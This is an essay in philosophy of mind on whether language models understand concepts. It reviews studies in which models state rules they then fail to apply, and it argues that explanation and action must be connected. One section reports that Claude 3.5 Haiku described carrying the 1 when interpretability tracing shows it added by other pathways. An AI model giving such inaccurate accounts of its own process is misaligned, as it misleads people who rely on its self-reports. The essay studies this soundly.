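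Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it a few times. The researchers therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before they measured its performance on ten more. This is close to the conjunction criterion, at least as a source of evidence. Requiring correct classifications as well as a definition improved later performance only modestly.

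This may be partly because the standard for success was high. A model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right nine times out of ten will do that only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). But if the models had understood some concepts fully and others not at all, a few correct uses should have been enough to separate the two, and later scores should have risen sharply. The small improvement suggests that the errors were scattered, so that a model could use a concept correctly several times and then misuse it.

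Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether a model's mistakes were consistent with one another. A person who believes in the 5, 8, 5 pattern will write haiku that way and approve of other people's haiku that follow it. The researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether each one was an example. They again doubled the rate of disagreement to get a score. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means that it disagreed with itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini scored 0.03, or 1.5%. The average was 0.22, or 11%.

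Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. That fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which was inconsistent only 2% of the time but got more than half of its edits wrong. A model can be consistent and still mistaken, like someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

Their last test used a wider range of questions. When a model had answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then mark its answers. Claude, for example, correctly identified two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later marked this answer wrong. Averaged over the nine models, the marking disagreed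 with the answer about 31% of the time. o3-mini, which had been so consistent about its own examples, did slightly worse than average here, at 33%.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. The study is good evidence that a system can define a concept correctly and still misuse it often, which is what matters most for philosophy, but we can infer little from it about how often today's models do so.

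### Stating a rule and failing to follow it

The mismatch is easier to check in arithmetic than in poetry, because arithmetic has a definite right answer. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 was greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the difference is −0.79. Asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained that one should line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. It used the same two numbers as an example and this time compared them correctly. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) takes this example to show a general defect in language models, which he calls "computational split-brain syndrome".

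Zhang's title reverses Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". He counts a good explanation as comprehension because we ordinarily judge people that way. But the example shows only accurate explanation without competent behaviour, and whether that amounts to comprehension is the question in dispute.

Zhang gives three reasons why models might have this gap between doing and explaining. The first is that a number such as 9.11 appears in training text as a date and a software version as well as a decimal, which affects what a model learns about it. He found that LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older model from Meta, continued the words "9.11 is a" with "day" or "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" or "decimal". The second is that models learn to do sums by storing patterns from their training examples rather than learning a procedure that works for any numbers. The third is that a model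 learns to predict the next token in both a description of long multiplication and a list of worked sums, but nothing in this training requires it to use the description when it does the sums.

This third reason is the most relevant to understanding, and Zhang offers some evidence for it. He wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as instructions for solving it, as an equation, and as a short story about a worker making parts. He then compared the patterns of numbers that each version produced inside LLaMA2-7B-chat. The patterns for instructions formed a separate group, while those for equations and stories were closer together. Zhang concludes that the model stores knowledge about a procedure separately from the ability to carry it out.

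That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A set of instructions and an equation differ in length, vocabulary and purpose, so we would expect a model to represent them differently even if it used the same knowledge to produce both. To show that the knowledge is separate, researchers would have to change what the model has learnt about the procedure and see whether its arithmetic stayed the same. Zhang also argues, mistakenly, that a model could never multiply exactly in a single pass through its network because multiplication lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems to which such networks are limited. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that whole-number multiplication is in TC⁰. Training may still fail to produce a network that multiplies exactly, but the network's design does not rule it out.

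Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models state a rule with how well they follow it. (They are not the group that wrote *Machine understanding*.) They gave models a list of fifteen English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in *s*". Using the same lists and rules, each model had to write the rule as a short computer program, judge the words one at a time, and list all the words that fit.

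They scored the answers with F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect selection and falls with each correct word missed and each wrong word included. If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, its score is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67. The table gives the scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

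| Size of model (adjustable numbers) | Writing the rule as a program | Judging one word at a time | Listing the words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| 7 billion | 0.978 | 0.657 | 0.405 |
| 14 billion | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.475 |

The smallest model could state the rule almost perfectly but found few of the words it applied to. Stating the rule was not much of an achievement, because the question already contained it and the model only had to translate it into a programming language. Translating a rule does not by itself show understanding, since a pupil could translate "add the tens" into Latin without understanding addition. Still, these scores rule out the simplest explanation for the poor lists, which is that the model did not know the rule.

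A better explanation is that language models process tokens rather than letters, which may make it hard for them to identify how a word is spelt. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with lists of numbers and rules such as "is even" and "is divisible by 3". The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, judged every number correctly when given them one at a time, but scored only 0.787 when it had to list the ones that fitted the rule. Difficulty in copying the words accounts for part of the problem in the smallest model, since 42% of the words it wrote were not on the original list, compared with only 1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Giving the 14-billion model a form with a box to tick beside each word raised its score from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below its score for judging.

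Part of the trouble seems to be that a model that answers at once must start its list before going through the words. A person who had to call out every word with a double letter after one glance at the page might also do badly, and nobody would say that she didn't understand what a double letter was.

The same group found a larger difference in programming. Programmers check code with tests, each of which runs the code on an input and compares the result with the expected one. Qwen2.5 models judged quite well whether a solution to a problem was correct, with scores between 0.74 and 0.90, but the tests they wrote for the same problems accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. The models usually chose sensible inputs but worked out the wrong expected results for them. When the researchers corrected the expected results in one model's tests, the number of usable test sets more than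 tripled, and these sets still caught about 95% of the incorrect solutions.

### Choosing one move and making another

In these studies, a model states something general and then fails to apply it to a case, or it may work out what to do in a particular case and then do something else. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, called this the knowing-doing gap. They had fairly small models from Google's Gemma 2 family play a game in which the player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown payouts. One good strategy is to score each button by its average payout so far, plus a bonus if the player has seldom tried it, because it may be better than it looks. The models often calculated these scores correctly in their written reasoning but then pressed the button with the best payout so far, even when another had the highest score. Training them by trial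 and error on their own reasoning narrowed the gap.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three even simpler cases in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They put OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a text maze on a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On every turn, it saw the whole maze and chose to go left, right, up or down. In these three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall, but when they asked it separately about the same position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

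Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's choices changed as it reasoned. They stopped it at many points, made it choose a move immediately, and in some cases asked it six questions about its situation. In 682 instances, its preferred move changed from one point to the next. If it had been correcting mistakes about the maze, its answers should have changed at the same time, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682. In 66 of the 161 instances where it went from a good move to a worse one, it answered all six questions correctly throughout.

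None of the six answers explains why one move is better than another. A person can know where all the walls are and still choose a bad route because she has not planned far enough ahead. Walking into a wall is harder to excuse, since anyone who knows the way is blocked can see without planning that the move is useless.

### Doing it without being able to say why

Some models do better in practice than their answers to questions suggest. Grammar is the clearest example. Researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives to a sentence by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. They can then compare two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A model that consistently gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability has learnt something about subject-verb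 agreement. Researchers can also ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical.

These methods often give different results. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) found that models generally did worse when asked for a judgement than when assessed by the probabilities they assigned. In the same year, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, and found that the models tended to say yes even when it wasn't. They concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and others replied in 2024 that the models were highly accurate when judged by which sentence in a pair they gave the higher probability.

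A model that uses the right form and then judges the wrong one acceptable is in some ways worse off than a native speaker who cannot state the rules of English, since she can usually tell that "the keys is" sounds wrong even if she has no idea why. The model's failure to answer correctly is part of the evidence about whether it can use its ability when it has to explain or judge, whatever probabilities it assigns to the two forms. Some philosophers would say that it still has a hidden competence which the question fails to bring out, and a general tendency to answer "yes" could hide one.

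*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ability to work out what a system will do with its ability to say why the system did it. The systems were simple machines that are always in one of several states. At each step, the machine receives inputs, gives an output and moves to another state according to fixed rules. In one task, the model received the rules and a series of inputs and had to work out what the machine would do. In the other, it received the rules and a record of what the machine had done, and had to identify the smallest set of inputs necessary for a particular output.

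One of their machines controls what happens to changes in a computer program. On the first day, a change passes its tests, a reviewer approves it, and the machine lets it proceed. Both inputs were necessary, because the machine would have put the change on hold if either had been missing. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the machine puts the change on hold. The machine was already in a state from which every input leads to "hold", so neither the tests nor the reviewer made any difference, even though the failed tests look like the cause. Recognising this requires asking what would have happened if the inputs had been different, which is the sort of question that Grimm's coffee drinker should be able to answer.

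Models were much better at following the machines than at explaining them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83% of the steps right when it had to work out what a machine would do. When it had to say which inputs were necessary, it got only 33% right, counting only steps where at least one input was necessary. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and 32% on the same two tasks. Across the six model versions that Holzer and colleagues tested, scores ranged from 75% to 96% on the first task and from 21% to 33% on the second. On the second task, the models usually erred by naming too many inputs.

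Holzer and colleagues regard identifying causes as a separate ability that models have not learnt. A less dramatic explanation is that identifying causes takes much more work than working out what a machine does. A machine with two yes-or-no inputs could receive 1,024 different series of inputs in five steps. Working out what it does requires following only one series, but showing that an input was necessary may require following many. As with the potemkin study, a comparison with people would help. Some programmers can step through a program line by line and still struggle to say which line caused a fault, and we don't usually conclude that they have no understanding of the program.

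Holzer and colleagues have some evidence that extra work is not the whole explanation. They trained small models on examples of the two tasks, then tested them on separate questions in which some input was always necessary. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 0% to 12% after training on a mixture of these examples and general instructions. It stayed at 0% when trained only on general instructions, mathematics or computer code. This suggests that practice in step-by-step problems does not by itself teach a model to pick out causes, although 12% is still a poor score.

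### What written reasoning changes

Most of the failures described so far come from models that had to answer without writing anything down first. Current models can usually write out their reasoning, so a procedure they state can influence what they do. If a model multiplying 23 by 17 first writes that 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, it only has to add these results to get 391. Zhang agrees that this helps but thinks it merely works around the defect. That seems too harsh, because a pupil who needs paper for long multiplication may understand it perfectly well.

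What a model has written does affect its next action. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b in the maze and inserted a sentence saying that its second choice of move was the correct one, it almost always switched to that move. Even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice, it switched 62.5% of the time. A sentence that did not favour any move changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. (Whether a model's written reasoning faithfully describes what led to its answer is a separate question.)

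Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure whether reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs. They estimated its beliefs about the maze from the patterns of numbers inside it, and inferred from its past moves how much it seemed to value each position. Their "belief-action gap" is the difference in expected value, given those beliefs, between the best available move and the one the model made. If going up was worth 2 and the model went right, which was worth 1.5, the gap would be 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

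The gap shrank after the model reasoned, but the model's position in the maze became harder to read from its internal numbers. In positions they had not used to develop their method, Okcu and colleagues could identify the exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than a clearer picture of the maze, perhaps from the way the model used what it already knew. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from the values fitting the model's choices better after reasoning. The values were derived from those choices, and they predicted the model's new moves only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

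Two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, were better at listing words than the Qwen models even without reasoning, scoring 0.673 and 0.881, against 0.932 and 0.961 for judging. When Wenhui Chen and colleagues let them reason briefly, their listing scores rose to 0.976 and 0.964, and for GPT-5.1 the difference between listing and judging became too small to distinguish from chance. With room to write, a model can go through the words one at a time and apply the rule to each, as a person would, so in this case the rule it could state did come to govern its answers.

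When the models wrote tests for computer programs, however, reasoning had mixed effects. Without reasoning, the tests that Opus 4.8 wrote for a sample of 80 problems accepted 49% of the correct solutions, and with reasoning they accepted 79%. For GPT-5.1, the figure fell from 39% to 32%, though the drop could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when a model has a short rule that it can apply to each case in turn. A programming problem described in ordinary English provides no such rule, and a model that thinks about it for longer may invent requirements.

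Holzer and colleagues found that extended reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 far better at recognising when a simple machine's outcome would have happened anyway, but hardly any better at naming exactly the right causes when some input was necessary. Its score rose from 4% to 79% over all the steps, including those where no input had mattered, but only from 24.4% to 24.8% on the steps where some input was necessary. Without reasoning, it named 98% of the necessary inputs, along with many unnecessary ones. With reasoning, it named fewer inputs of both kinds and only 42% of the necessary ones, counting answers in an unreadable format as failures.

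## Is it enough to have both correct behaviour and a correct explanation?

The models in these studies all got something wrong, so someone who holds the conjunction criterion can accept the results. The harder cases for this view are systems that get both their behaviour and their explanations right.

### The criterion at its best

Each half of the criterion makes up for a weakness in the other. A teacher can find out whether a pupil has only memorised a proof by asking her to use it, and whether she has only learnt a drill by asking her why it works. Both checks rely only on what the pupil says and does. Competence already includes success at new tasks, and the criterion is strongest if the explanations must also hold up under further questioning. We would normally say that a person who could do all this for addition understood it.

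In philosophy, the view closest to this one is Wilfrid Sellars's account of observation in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Robert Brandom calls it a "two-ply" account and explains it in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* with a parrot that has learnt to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but a human observer also knows that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red, and that being red rules out being green. She can offer "it's red" as a reason for something else, and give reasons for it if someone doubts her. On this account, observing that something is red requires both responding reliably and mastering such inferences.

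On Brandom's account, reliable reports and correct inferences are not enough to make an observer, because conclusions must follow from the report itself for the one who makes it. Suppose a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red" at red things sits next to a loudspeaker that keeps announcing that red things are coloured and scarlet things are red. The pair produces reliable reports and correct inferences, but Brandom would not count it as an observer. A person who says "That's red" commits herself to its being coloured, but nothing follows for the parrot from its squawk, whatever the loudspeaker announces.

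According to deVries and Coates, Sellars also required the observer to know that her report is a reliable sign of what it reports. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, objects that Brandom lets experience contribute to such knowledge only as a cause. These philosophers disagree about how responding and reasoning are connected, but none of them thinks that having both is enough without a connection.

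### A machine in two parts

We can apply the argument about the parrot and the loudspeaker to addition. Imagine a machine that adds pairs of two-digit numbers and has two unconnected parts in one case. One part stores all 8,100 sums in a table and prints the one we ask for. The other stores a textbook chapter on place value, with an index that matches questions to paragraphs. If we enter 36 + 59, the machine prints 95. If we ask why we carry the 1, it prints that 6 and 9 make one ten and five ones, and that the 1 stands for the ten.

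1. The machine gets every sum in its domain right, so it has behavioural competence.
2. Its answers to questions about carrying are true and relevant, so it has explanatory accuracy.
3. If the conjunction criterion is correct, the machine therefore understands two-digit addition.
4. Nothing in the machine secures the match between its sums and its explanations. A false chapter would leave the sums as they are, and a faulty table would leave the chapter as it is.
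5. A system does not understand a subject if its performance and its explanations match only by accident.
6. So the machine does not understand two-digit addition, and the conjunction criterion is false.

Unlike Block's lookup machine, this one would fit on a cheap memory card.

One objection to the first premise is that two-digit sums are too small a domain for real competence. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, holds that a system knows a domain if it can give an unlimited number of independent answers while the length of its own description stays fixed. A table fails this test. But we can replace the table with a chip that runs a short program for adding numbers of any length, and supply as much working memory as it needs. By Choi's definition, the chip knows addition. The rest of the argument is unaffected, since a false chapter would still make no difference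 to the sums. Even if the chapter were about cookery, the chip would still meet the definition. If the definition captured understanding, which Choi leaves for separate treatment, we could drop explanation from the criterion.

The fifth premise matters most, and the example may make it seem more plausible than it is. A table and an index are crude, and we might deny that they understand even if they were connected. To find out whether the missing connection matters, we should improve the parts and leave the gap between them. Suppose the sums come from the chip, and the explanations come from a good teacher who sits inside the case and never sees the sums. The machine now contains some understanding, but it is the teacher's. If the chip develops a fault and starts losing the carried 1, the machine will print 85 for 36 + 59 while the teacher correctly explains why the ten must not go missing.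 If we let her see the sums and overrule the chip, the machine will print 95. Both versions have the same parts, so the connection must explain why only the second corrects the error.

A defender of the criterion could answer that the first version was never competent, because competence includes noticing and correcting mistakes. That is a reasonable demand, but a defender who makes it concedes most of the argument. If an agent has to use what it can explain to correct its sums, then its explanations and its sums have to be connected, and the conjunction criterion now requires that connection too.

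### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does something close to what our imaginary pupil does when she adds by rounding and recites a speech about carrying. They traced which internal features contributed to the model's answer when it added 36 and 59, and found two main pathways working in parallel.

| Stage | Last-digit pathway | Approximate pathway |
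|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | the last digits, 6 and 9 | the rough size of each number |
| Looking up the combination | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | something near 36 plus something near 60 |
| Result | the sum ends in 5 | the sum is near 92 |

The model then combined the two results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The middle row works rather like the addition table that children memorise. In related experiments, when researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 and left the approximate pathway mostly intact, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the 9 instead, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the exact numbers are limited evidence. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate of size, and the traced process never turns a 15 into a 5 and a carried 1.

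Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to give the sum in one word and then briefly explain how it got it. The model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Yet when they traced the one-word answer, they found the same features active as before.

The reply is almost exactly what the pupil told her teacher at the start. It is a correct but thin domain explanation, because column addition does lead to 95 by those steps, but the reply leaves out that the carried 1 is a ten. It is mostly false as a self-explanation. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the tracing corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through a different process.

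The model used the same features for much more than this one sum, which alone would not amount to competence. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 was 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

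Tracing of this kind is incomplete, so some part of the model may carry even though the diagram doesn't show it. Work on other models gives some support to this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum and contribute to its answers. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), researchers altered the circuit for one digit to see whether a carry would pass to the next. They found that the digit circuits worked largely independently, and concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for methods of studying the inside of models, includes a search for an internal record of whether a sum involves a carry. The researchers seemed to find one, but only with examples in which the carry and the tens digit always changed together. The evidence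 disappeared with randomly chosen examples, so they had probably found the tens digit.

Claude's addition therefore resembles the two-part machine more than the pupil who carries because she knows that ten ones make a ten. The model met the conjunction criterion on this occasion if the criterion requires only correct sums and correct domain explanations, but failed it if a correct self-explanation is also required. This suggests that the criterion could easily be repaired by requiring all three.

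### A report that is true by luck

The repair fails because a system can also describe its own workings correctly by luck. Some networks do carry the 1 when they add. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network on which language models are based, that were trained to add numbers. It found that separate parts of these networks added the digits in each column, compared the totals with ten, determined where a 1 had to be carried, and added it.

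Such a network only adds and cannot describe what it does. But in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) took a network that could add six-digit numbers, copied it into a larger one, and trained the larger one mainly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction.

Suppose an engineer put a carrying network into Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same way and routed every sum through it, but didn't change whatever produces the model's account of itself. The model's explanation would still be that it had carried the 1, and this would now be true. But it gave the same explanation before the change, when it was false, so the explanation would be correct only by coincidence.

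Asking for more detail would not help either, because each new statement could also be true by luck. We could require the model to say which column it added first and where it kept the carried 1, but it might have picked up those sentences from a textbook too, and the engineer could choose a network that happened to fit them.

Epistemologists know this pattern from *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a three-page paper that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it, because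 his grounds have nothing to do with what makes it true. Many philosophers then proposed a further condition for knowledge, and others found new cases in which someone met that condition too and was still right only by luck.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) applies the same idea to programs built around language models. Such a program may treat a claim that a model generated as if it were an observation. If the claim happens to be true, the program is in much the same position as Smith.

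Gettier's cases do not prove that the two-part machine lacks understanding, because Smith's luck, like that of Kvanvig's dyslexic reader, is not in the link between two of his own abilities. But they do show why we should be wary of any definition whose conditions a system can meet separately.

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, also from 1963, is a closer comparison because it concerns how what someone does relates to the reasons she could give. Suppose a woman in a stuffy room opens the window to call to a friend in the street. She would also like some fresh air, which is a good reason to open it, and she could truthfully mention the stuffiness if we asked her to defend what she did. But that is not why she opened it. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must be among the causes of the action. Claude likewise had a good reason available for answering 95,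 since column addition gives that result, but the evidence suggests that it did not answer 95 for that reason.

The woman may still understand ventilation. One action done for a different reason tells us little, and we would begin to doubt her understanding only if stuffiness never led her to open a window, however well she talked about ventilation. The same is true of a pupil who knows how to carry and why it works, but rounds because it is quicker. The argument from accident is therefore more convincing when applied to how an agent's explanations can affect its behaviour on many occasions than to what produced a single answer.

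### Two experiments with tuning

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues from experiments that an agent's explanations and actions must be connected. He calls an explanation coherent if its steps follow from one another, and grounded if the cause it names has the effects it predicts. A change may improve things whether or not the explanation behind it is right. He set out to show that we should not take a language model's coherent explanation as a sign that it is true or that the model will act well, though we tend to take coherent explanations this way.

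In each round, the model, usually Claude Opus 4.5, looked at measurements of a system, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting its performance, chose a change from a fixed list, and saw the result.

In the first task, the model tried to make short numerical programs run faster by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the processor. The model had 12 changes to choose from. The measurements were crude ones, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a small, fast memory. Of the model's changes, 72% helped, but only 41% of its hypotheses fitted the measurements. For one program, it suggested processing several numbers at once to reduce these cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of misses stayed at about 22.17%, so the improvement must have come from something else.

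In the second task, the model adjusted how a small image-recognition network learns. This time it had 24 changes to choose from, and the measurements showed directly how well the network was learning. Now 90% of its hypotheses fitted the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped. In one round, it correctly said that switching to a different training method had made learning unstable. It then limited the size of the network's adjustments, but the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

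Chacón Sartori suggests that when the measurements give little information, the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training, which often work for reasons other than the ones it gives. When the measurements are clear, it can easily identify what is wrong, but that isn't enough to work out which of the 24 changes will fix it. He concludes that neither success nor an accurate explanation is enough for understanding, and that both together may not be enough "if the connection between explanation and action is accidental rather than constitutive". Besides coherence and grounding, he therefore requires a basing relation between explanation and action. The agent must do the right thing *because of* what it correctly explains. He calls the combination "integrated justification" and thinks all three parts are necessary, but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

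The experiments do not test this last requirement. Chacón Sartori counted how often the changes helped and how often the hypotheses fitted, but neither count shows why the model chose a change. It may have chosen to process several numbers at once because it wrongly believed this would reduce cache misses. Limiting the adjustments was a sensible response to unstable learning, so the model may have acted on that diagnosis too, even if the change didn't help. Chacón Sartori takes both cases as signs that the model's actions are not based on its explanations, but we would see the same results if it always acted on its explanations and was sometimes wrong about the cause of a problem or how to fix it.

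Challenging the conjunction criterion would require looking at the rounds in which the change helped and the hypothesis also fitted. In the second task, these must have been at least half of the total, because 60% and 90% must overlap by at least 50%. Chacón Sartori did not test whether the hypothesis had guided the choice in those rounds.

His idea of basing also changes. He describes a craftsman who strikes the chisel in the right place but can't explain why, and credits him with basing. Defining basing as acting from an explanation would exclude the craftsman. But if acting from experience is enough, a model that follows rules of thumb from its training would seem to qualify too.

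Chacón Sartori thinks his percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points, and a measurement can also move in the predicted direction for an unrelated reason. In an appendix, he reports compiler tests in which he varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. On average, 33.3% of its changes helped when it saw five rounds and 20.0% when it saw ten, compared with 72% in the main results. He does not explain the difference. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the rate of mismatches between action and explanation from 50% to 20% but did not make the programs faster.

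### Is the missing connection really a fault?

A defender of the conjunction criterion might say that a system with two unconnected parts has two understandings, and that it is a mistake to look for just one. In the machine with the teacher inside, the chip would understand how to add and the teacher would understand why the method works. Queloz and Beckmann give this view some support by arguing that we habitually trace everything a person can do with a subject to a single source of understanding, whereas a language model's output comes from many mechanisms of uneven quality.

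That is a good reason not to insist on a single mechanism. Claude adds using two main pathways, and this seems no worse than a person estimating an answer and then working out the last digit, because the pathways combine to give one result. But this does not justify the conjunction criterion. If the teacher's understanding is enough for the machine to understand addition, then the chip is unnecessary. If hers is not enough, it is hard to see how a chip she has no contact with could supply the rest. Suppose one clerk in an office adds well but can't explain how, another explains well but can't add, and the two never speak. The office meets the criterion although neither clerk does, and nobody there could both find an error in a customer's bill and explain it.

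Another defence is that the match between a model's sums and its explanations is no accident. Claude learnt both from the same text, in which people had written correct sums and true explanations because both follow from how numbers work. Similarly, two radio-controlled clocks agree because they receive the same signal, although neither affects the other.

Shared training explains why we can expect a model that adds well to explain carrying well, so on familiar subjects each ability is some evidence of the other. But the two parts of the two-part machine may also have a common cause, if one engineer installed both the table and the chapter, and this hardly seems to give the machine understanding. A connection is accidental in the relevant sense if nothing *in the agent* secures it. Unless something inside the model keeps its sums and explanations in step, they are like two clocks that someone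 set to the same time last year and nothing has corrected since. Shared training also did not make Claude's report of its own method true. Claude learnt from people's writing to say that it carries, but it learnt to add in another way.

The defence would be stronger if training had given the two abilities some parts in common. If the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped Claude write that 6 and 9 make 15, damage to that feature would disturb both its sums and its explanation. The two would then match at that step because of the shared feature, not by accident or just because the abilities had the same origin.

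A deeper objection is that an explanation need not describe what produced an answer, because its purpose is to justify the answer. Sellars held that to say someone knows something is to place her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe an event inside her. A mathematician's proof justifies her theorem even if she first arrived at the theorem by guessing. Claude's account of carrying justifies the answer 95 in the same way, whatever happened inside the model.

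This seems right about domain explanations, so a false self-explanation does not by itself show that a system fails to understand addition. (It is still false, because the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer and it described something it apparently had not done.) But justifying a claim also brings obligations. If the mathematician finds a gap in her proof, she must repair it, find another proof or stop saying that she has proved the theorem. The two-part machine can do nothing like this. If a misprint in the chapter implied that 36 + 59 was 85, the machine would print the misprint when asked for an explanation and 95 when asked for the sum, and neither would count against the other.

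So an explanation can justify an answer without having produced it, but the agent must be able to use the explanation to check and correct the answer. Claude might meet this condition even though its first answer came from two pathways that involve no carrying. Suppose it had answered 85, noticed while writing out the columns that it had left out the carried 1, and corrected itself to 95. The explanation would then have been the reason for the second answer, even though it played no part in the first.

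## What would connect an explanation to an action in the right way?

An agent that corrects 85 to 95 because it has noticed a missing ten is acting on its explanation. It is hard to say what this "because" requires, but an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to distinguish the possibilities. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If nothing goes wrong, the list and the detective's record will match. If the list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective then writes "butter" for the margarine, that mistake is in the record.

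We can add a neighbour who heard the wife read out the list and wrote it down too. The neighbour's notes will also match the shopping, though they neither guided the man nor recorded what he did. They match because the notes and the shopping both result from the wife's decision.

An explanation can match an action in any of these ways.

| Structure | Causal diagram | The pupil who adds 36 and 59 |
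|---|---|---|
| Guidance | explanation → action | She thinks that ten ones make a ten, and so she carries the 1 |
| Reading off | explanation ← process → action | She carries the 1, and her memory of doing so leads her to say that she did |
| Common source | explanation ← grasp → action | Her grasp of place value leads her to carry the 1, and to explain carrying when the teacher asks |

The diagrams for reading off and for a common source have the same shape, but the explanations are about different things. Reading off produces a self-explanation, while a common source can produce a domain explanation, because the pupil grasps a fact about tens and ones rather than about herself.

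### Guidance

Davidson and Chacón Sartori both describe guidance. Davidson claims that the reason for which someone acts must be among the causes of the action, and Chacón Sartori requires that an agent do the right thing because of what it correctly explains. Guidance fits the pupil whose sums would start to go wrong if she came to think that the carried 1 was worth only one.

Anscombe also thought that an agent's knowledge shapes the action, but she would have objected to drawing an arrow from one to the other. A man pumping water into a tank doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, said that it is "the cause of what it understands". Many of her readers take her to mean that the man's knowledge makes his arm movements count as filling the tank, rather than being an earlier event that triggers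 them. On that reading, what he could say about his action and the action itself are not separate things that need connecting. Frost (2012) develops Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance into a general account of intentional action.

Davidson replied that people don't always know what they are intentionally doing. Someone who presses hard with a pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. A follower of Anscombe could answer that if the tenth sheet is blank, the mistake is still in what he did and not in his idea of what he was doing. Even so, her account covers only what people know about their own actions. The man at the pump may know that he is filling the tank without knowing how a pump works.

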